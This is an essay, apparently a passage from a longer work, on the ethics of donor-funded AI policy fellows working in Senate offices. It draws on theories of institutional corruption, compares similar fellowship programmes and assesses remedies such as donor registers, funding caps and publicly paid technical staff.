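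Critics have long told effective altruists to reform political institutions instead of treating the symptoms of poverty. In *The Effective Altruist's Political Problem*, Lechterman (2020) warns that following this advice could bring more private money into politics, which can drown out people who have less of it. Donors who pay for fellows have in a sense taken the critics' advice, and have run into the problem Lechterman predicted.

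Saunders-Hastings accepts, as an important exception, that elite philanthropy may be tolerable as a "countervailing force" against stronger undemocratic influences, according to *Private virtues, public vices*, Boesch's (2024) review of her book. Longtermist donors could say they counterbalance the technology companies. That defence was weaker while Moskovitz owned part of one of those companies, and it doesn't justify outspending civil rights groups, which have far less money than either side.

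### Can a gift corrupt an office without a bribe?

Political theorists use "institutional corruption" for harm that honest people can do while following the rules. In *Two Concepts of Corruption*, the political philosopher Dennis Thompson says it occurs when an institution receives a benefit that is useful for its proper work, and regularly does a service for the giver under conditions that tend to undermine the institution's own procedures. The usefulness of the gift is therefore no defence. Excellent work by an AI expert, provided free to a senator, is the kind of benefit Thompson means.

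His main example, in *Theories of Institutional Corruption* (2018), is the Keating Five. These senators improperly intervened with regulators on behalf of Charles Keating, a savings-and-loan businessman who had given money to their campaigns. Senators are supposed to raise campaign money and help constituents, and at least some of the five didn't seem to have a typical corrupt politician's motives, but mixing the two still did damage.

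Thompson judges such cases by whether legislators decide on the merits, follow fair rules, and keep the public's confidence. A fellow could easily help an office decide on the merits, for example by explaining that a proposed safety test doesn't work. The programmes also seem to follow the rules. They do worst on public confidence, because citizens often can't find out whose money paid for a fellow. But the second part of Thompson's definition of institutional corruption, a regular service to the giver, is unproven. Without it, the programmes create only a risk of institutional corruption.

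Lawrence Lessig, a law professor, defines institutional corruption as a systematic and strategic influence, even a legal one, that diverts an institution from its purpose or makes it less effective, including by weakening public trust (*Institutional Corruption Defined*, 2013). This definition also requires an effect, and nobody has shown that fellows changed a bill, so a critic can't yet show that they have diverted Congress from its purpose.

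The part about trust is easier to satisfy, perhaps too easy. If a newspaper wrongly accused a programme of secretly running the Senate and readers believed it, trust would fall through no fault of the programme. Lessig partly deals with this by distinguishing whether people trust an institution from whether they have reason to. He also says that a corrupting influence shouldn't necessarily be stopped, because its benefits may outweigh the harm. For example, few people regret the *Washington Post*'s effect on Richard Nixon's presidency, even though it counts as corrupting by Lessig's definition.

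Lessig's idea of "dependence corruption", which the *University of Chicago Magazine* describes, probably fits placement best. Politicians listen to the people whose money they need, without anyone making a deal. Similarly, an office with a fellow may want another one next year, the fellow may want Horizon's help in finding a job, and Horizon wants its next grant. Each has a reason not to annoy whoever it depends on, even without a threat. A contributor to Boston Review's *The Power and Influence of Grantors* warns that public institutions in need of money may compromise good decision-making to court a foundation.

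There is a little evidence of this pressure among researchers. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp wrote a paper criticising the field of existential risk while working at Oxford and Cambridge institutes that study it. In *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, Cremer describes losing friends and collaborators over the paper. One of their disagreements was whether effective altruist funders would stop supporting Cremer, Kemp and their institutes. This shows that people feared the funders' reaction, but not that the funders would have punished anyone. A fellow who doubts the case for an AI bill could have the same worry and say nothing.

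### A minority's view of risk

Cremer and Kemp's *Democratising Risk* (2021) argues that the study of existential risk relies too heavily on a combination of three unusual beliefs: strong longtermism, total utilitarianism (the view that we should maximise total well-being) and transhumanism, which sees value in people becoming something more than human. Cremer and Kemp cite a survey in which fewer than a quarter of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the broader family that includes utilitarianism. They think it is dangerous to give a tiny minority privileged influence over everyone's fate, and mention the Centre for Long-Term Resilience as a channel into the British government. Cremer and Kemp (2024) add that the approach suits elites who are themselves contributing to existential risk.

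Cremer and Kemp concede that an unpopular view may be correct. Opponents of slavery were once a small minority, and few reforms would begin if people had to win a majority before arguing for them. But an abolitionist who published a pamphlet had to persuade readers who knew who was behind it. A fellow in a senator's office also has to persuade the senator, but voters may never hear the argument.

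Whether the minority view matters depends on the bill. Almost everyone wants to avoid human extinction, and most Americans polled in 2026 saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. A law against selling AI that helps people build biological weapons can be justified without any theory about the far future.

Other laws might depend on a contested moral view about future people. Suppose a rule costs $1 billion and lowers the chance of extinction by one in a billion. Counting only the 8 billion people alive now, it saves eight lives on average, at $125 million each, which is roughly ten times what US agencies usually consider worthwhile. Counting 100 trillion future people as well, it saves 100,000 lives at $10,000 each. A fellow who recommends this rule is relying almost entirely on the contested view, and both the senator and the voters should know that before the senator agrees.

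### Is the host's consent enough?

Supporters can answer much of this by pointing out that an elected senator chooses the fellow, directs the work and decides what to introduce, including whether to adopt the fellow's draft as the senator's own bill.

The Pentagon's congressional fellows are a useful test of this argument because they aren't suspected of longtermism. About ninety military officers work in Congress each year. Markiewicz, who has advised members of both chambers on defence, argues in *When Military Fellows Replace Hill Staff* (2026) that these fellows often end up writing the laws that govern their own departments. He says overworked offices tend to adopt the first clean draft they receive and make only small edits. He acknowledges that members direct the fellows, but he distinguishes this from writing the laws themselves.

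His article is an opinion piece and doesn't document a particular bill, but the mechanism is plausible. The effect should be stronger for AI than for defence, because an office with no AI specialist has nobody who can tell whether a technical definition is too broad. The senator is still responsible for the bill but can't easily supervise the person who wrote it.

Free labour also makes consent less informative. Suppose a senator can afford one more aide and would hire a housing expert. If Horizon offers an AI fellow at no cost, the senator will probably take both. That consent shows only that the senator prefers having an AI expert to having no additional aide. With $130,000 to spend freely, the same senator might have hired a second housing expert.

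Each Senate office can make a sensible choice about its own fellow, but no senator consents to the overall pattern. Congress as a whole can end up with many more people working on AI than on subjects without a wealthy funder. The House's long-standing ban on private support covers even free help that members would gladly accept, so the House already treats a member's consent as insufficient.

The offices' consent still gives these placements some legitimacy. Horizon's fellows usually get several offers, so offices want them, and a member who distrusts a fellow can end the arrangement. This is much better than a donor imposing staff on unwilling offices, but consent would provide more legitimacy if voters could see what their representative had agreed to.

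### Better than relying on lobbyists?

Congress would still be subject to outside influence without fellows. The host of The UnPopulist, a political podcast, says Congress struggles to write its own bills or check the executive without help from the lobbyists it is supposed to regulate. If a company tells a senator that a safety test is impossible, a fellow who has built AI systems may be the only person in the office who can dispute the claim.

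This is a good argument for having the fellow if the fellow is more independent than the lobbyist. Colleagues may be less sceptical of the fellow's advice, because a lobbyist has a known client while the fellow looks like a member of staff. That lower scepticism is appropriate only if the sponsor has no influence over the advice.

The comparison also leaves out the option of Congress paying for its own experts. Free fellows might even make that less likely, because Congress might feel less need to pay for AI staff while donors do. Lechterman describes a similar worry about foreign aid, that free health services from charities reduce the pressure on governments to provide their own. But members who have had a good fellow might also see how useful an AI expert is and create a permanent job for one. Nobody seems to have tested which happens more often.

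### Who speaks for people who don't exist yet?

Longtermists have a further defence that most interest groups can't use. John and MacAskill point out in *Longtermist Institutional Reform* that future generations have essentially no political representation, while elected officials usually plan only two to five years ahead. If democracy already excludes most of the people its decisions will affect, a fellow who speaks for them might make democracy fairer.

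Mark Warren, a theorist whose work Thompson reviews, holds that everyone a decision might affect should have a chance to influence it in proportion to their stake. Taken literally, this would give future people an enormous say over any decision that could cause extinction.

But future people can't say what they want or dismiss a representative who gets it wrong. Their interests may also conflict. Cautious AI laws might help people born in 2060 by preventing a disaster, or harm them by delaying a cure. A donor who claims to represent future people is acting on a personal theory of what is good for them. Other donors could make the same claim for the opposite policy, and some people who want AI to develop faster argue that delay would lead to the loss of future lives.

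The reforms John and MacAskill propose are also public. They want government research institutes with the power to choose their own subjects, and published assessments of how major laws would affect posterity. More tentatively, they suggest legislative houses for future generations. They also propose "futures assemblies" of 50 to 250 randomly chosen citizens, who would advise the government on behalf of future people. Members would serve about two years, perhaps on a legislator's salary.

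No government has set up such an assembly, but Ireland's citizens' assembly, established in 2016, led to a referendum on removing the country's constitutional ban on abortion. A random group of citizens can't know what people in 2300 will want either, but it resembles the population, and no donor picks its members. Future people's lack of a vote is therefore a good reason to build public institutions, but a much weaker reason to let a private donor fill the gap.

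A longtermist could reply that the danger is too urgent to wait for new institutions. Many philosophers of democracy allow exceptions when ordinary procedures would lead to a grave injustice, as when a court stops a majority from persecuting a minority. If a fellow's advice were the only way to avert a catastrophe, few people would object to who paid the salary. But we can't identify such a case in advance, and nearly every political movement believes its own cause is exceptional. An emergency also wouldn't justify hiding the donor's name.

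### Do people apply one standard?

Much of the case against Horizon also applies to programmes that attract far less criticism.

| People placed | Who pays | What the payer might gain |
|---|---|---|
| American Nuclear Society fellows | A society of nuclear professionals | Laws that help its members' industry |
| TechCongress fellows | Donors, with a 2023 grant from Horizon | Depends on the donor |
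| AI fellows placed by the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) | Technology companies | Favourable rules for their own products |
| White House science staff | Eric Schmidt's philanthropy | Policies that suit his views or investments |
| Horizon fellows | Good Ventures and donors whose names aren't public | Progress on the donors' priorities and, until early 2025, possible gains on Moskovitz's Anthropic shares |
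| Military fellows | Defense Department | Bigger budgets or lighter oversight |

Tim Stretton suggested that a fellow should never work on a sponsor's policy interests. Fellows in the nuclear fellowship would have broken that rule more clearly than any Horizon fellow is known to have done. They worked on the ADVANCE Act, which was meant to help the nuclear industry, and the society described that work as an achievement.

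The AAAS's AI fellows present the most obvious financial conflict of interest. Politico reported in December 2023 that companies including Microsoft, OpenAI and Google were helping to pay for them. The companies supported fellows in the Senate through the AAAS, a respected scientific society, much as Horizon's donors do through Horizon. Anyone who finds Horizon's arrangement suspicious should be more worried about this one, because the bills were about the companies' own products.

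Some critics have been consistent. POGO, where Stretton worked, had complained in 2016 about a fellow on the payroll of a national laboratory's contractor, and Politico investigated Schmidt's money before it investigated Open Philanthropy's. Senator Cruz was less careful, since he grouped Schmidt and Moskovitz with the AI companies.

Horizon's defenders cite the AAAS and TechCongress as precedents. They should also say whether they would accept a fellow paid by OpenAI in the office that writes the rules for OpenAI. If they wouldn't, they need a reason other than trust in their own donors' intentions.

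There are fair reasons to treat the programmes differently. The AAAS's ordinary fellowships cover many sciences, so no single donor's interest determines what most fellows work on. Horizon concentrates on a few technologies, and its predecessor selected partly for shared priorities, but Horizon has no product to sell. Taxpayers rather than donors fund the military fellows, who still have a conflict of interest because their loyalty may not be to Congress.

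One test of consistency is to imagine the same fellow working on the same bill with funding from a different donor. Someone who would accept the fellow if Moskovitz provided the funding but not if an oil company did, when neither stood to profit, is judging the cause rather than the method.

### What would each remedy fix?

In a hypothetical case, a Horizon fellow in a Senate office is drafting a bill to make companies test advanced AI models before release. One donor supplies 60% of the programme's money through a donor-advised fund and also supports a nonprofit that tests AI models.

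A public register of original donors would show who funds Horizon. At present a citizen could learn only that Horizon pays this fellow. The register would list the fellow, the office, the subject and every large donor, including those who give through another organisation. A rival expert who saw that a donor also funds a testing nonprofit would know to check the clause on who may carry out tests. Markiewicz proposes a similar public roster for military fellows.

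The register would not make influence more equal, since the donor could still pay for fellows when others can't. It would cost little to run, but it has serious drawbacks, because some donors would stop giving and a hostile administration could use the list to punish fellows. Horizon could also publish the names of its donors now, without waiting for Congress.

Recusal keeps people off matters in which they have a conflict of interest. If the fellow had to avoid everything that interests the donor, the fellow couldn't work on the bill, and the senator would lose the only person in the office who understands it. A narrower rule would let the fellow work on the bill except for the clause that decides whether nonprofits may carry out the tests. That seems about right, but it works only if the office knows who the donor is and what else the donor funds.

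Markiewicz suggests restricting fellows' tasks instead. In a member's office, military fellows could brief people and write technical memos, but could not be the main author of a bill. In this case, the fellow would explain what the tests can detect, and a permanent aide would write the text. The office would also tell Congress's legislative lawyers that a fellow had worked on it. This restriction protects the senator's control better than recusal does, but a busy aide might copy the memo into the text unchanged.

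If many donors paid into a common fund with an independent board, the 60% donor would find it harder to reward or punish this programme, so the fellow would have less reason to worry about what any one donor thinks of the bill. But pooling does little if the donors all want similar things. Several technology companies shared the cost of the AAAS's AI fellows, for example, and all of them had a stake in AI law. The board would also need to be free to spend the money on subjects other than AI, or the donors would still decide which problems get staff. A donor who cares only about AI might then decline to contribute.

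A Boston Review contributor suggests capping one donor's share of a programme's funding, borrowing from the rule that public charities must show significant public support to keep their tax status. The cap could be 25%, for instance. The fellow's programme would then survive if its biggest donor opposed the bill and withdrew.

Horizon lists $30.1 million in grants for 2022 to 2024, of which Good Ventures supplied $11.8 million. If the other donors had given the same $18.3 million, a 25% cap would have limited Good Ventures to $6.1 million. The lost $5.7 million would have paid for about 30 placements at the average cost of the 2022 class. A cap would also have prevented the first class, which Open Philanthropy funded alone, so new programmes would need to be exempt for a few years. Donors could easily evade the cap through donor-advised funds unless somebody checked whose money the funds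 held. Even then, several donors could follow the same adviser, as Coefficient Giving now encourages them to do.

Thompson recommends that reformers find another way to meet the need that the corrupting influence serves. In this case, Congress would pay for its own technical staff, so the senator could hire the same fellow on a public salary, with no donor involved.

Congress once had a research body for such questions, the Office of Technology Assessment, which produced 750 studies between 1972 and 1995. John and MacAskill cite a 1990 survey in which 91% of congressional staff found its reports useful or very useful. They also cite an estimate that its work on synthetic fuels helped save about $60 billion, but, as with claims about fellows' achievements, Congress might have saved the money anyway. A revived office could tell the senator which AI tests are reliable, and every other member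 could read its report too. It would overlap somewhat with the GAO, which now does technology assessments.

Fellows are most valuable for urgent work, such as redrafting a clause by the next morning, which a research office probably couldn't do. For that, Congress would need experts in its own offices or a shared team that members could call on at short notice, as Markiewicz proposes for defence. At a salary of $200,000, one expert for each of the 535 voting members would cost about $107 million a year. A shared team of 50 would cost $10 million and might be enough for AI.

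Paying these experts with public money would still leave some problems. Congress abolished the Office of Technology Assessment, and could abolish a successor whenever a majority disliked its advice. A publicly paid expert may also have strong views about AI, or hope to work for an AI company later. But voters can hold Congress responsible for whom it hires and what it spends, which they can't do with a donor.

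In the case of the fellow with the testing bill, using the register and having a permanent aide write the bill would do the most good with the fewest drawbacks, and the senator would still have the fellow's help. Public funding is the better long-term answer, and donors could help bring it about by treating their programmes as the kind of audition Reich describes. They could publish what the fellows did, tell Congress which posts they think it should take over, and set a date to stop paying for those posts.
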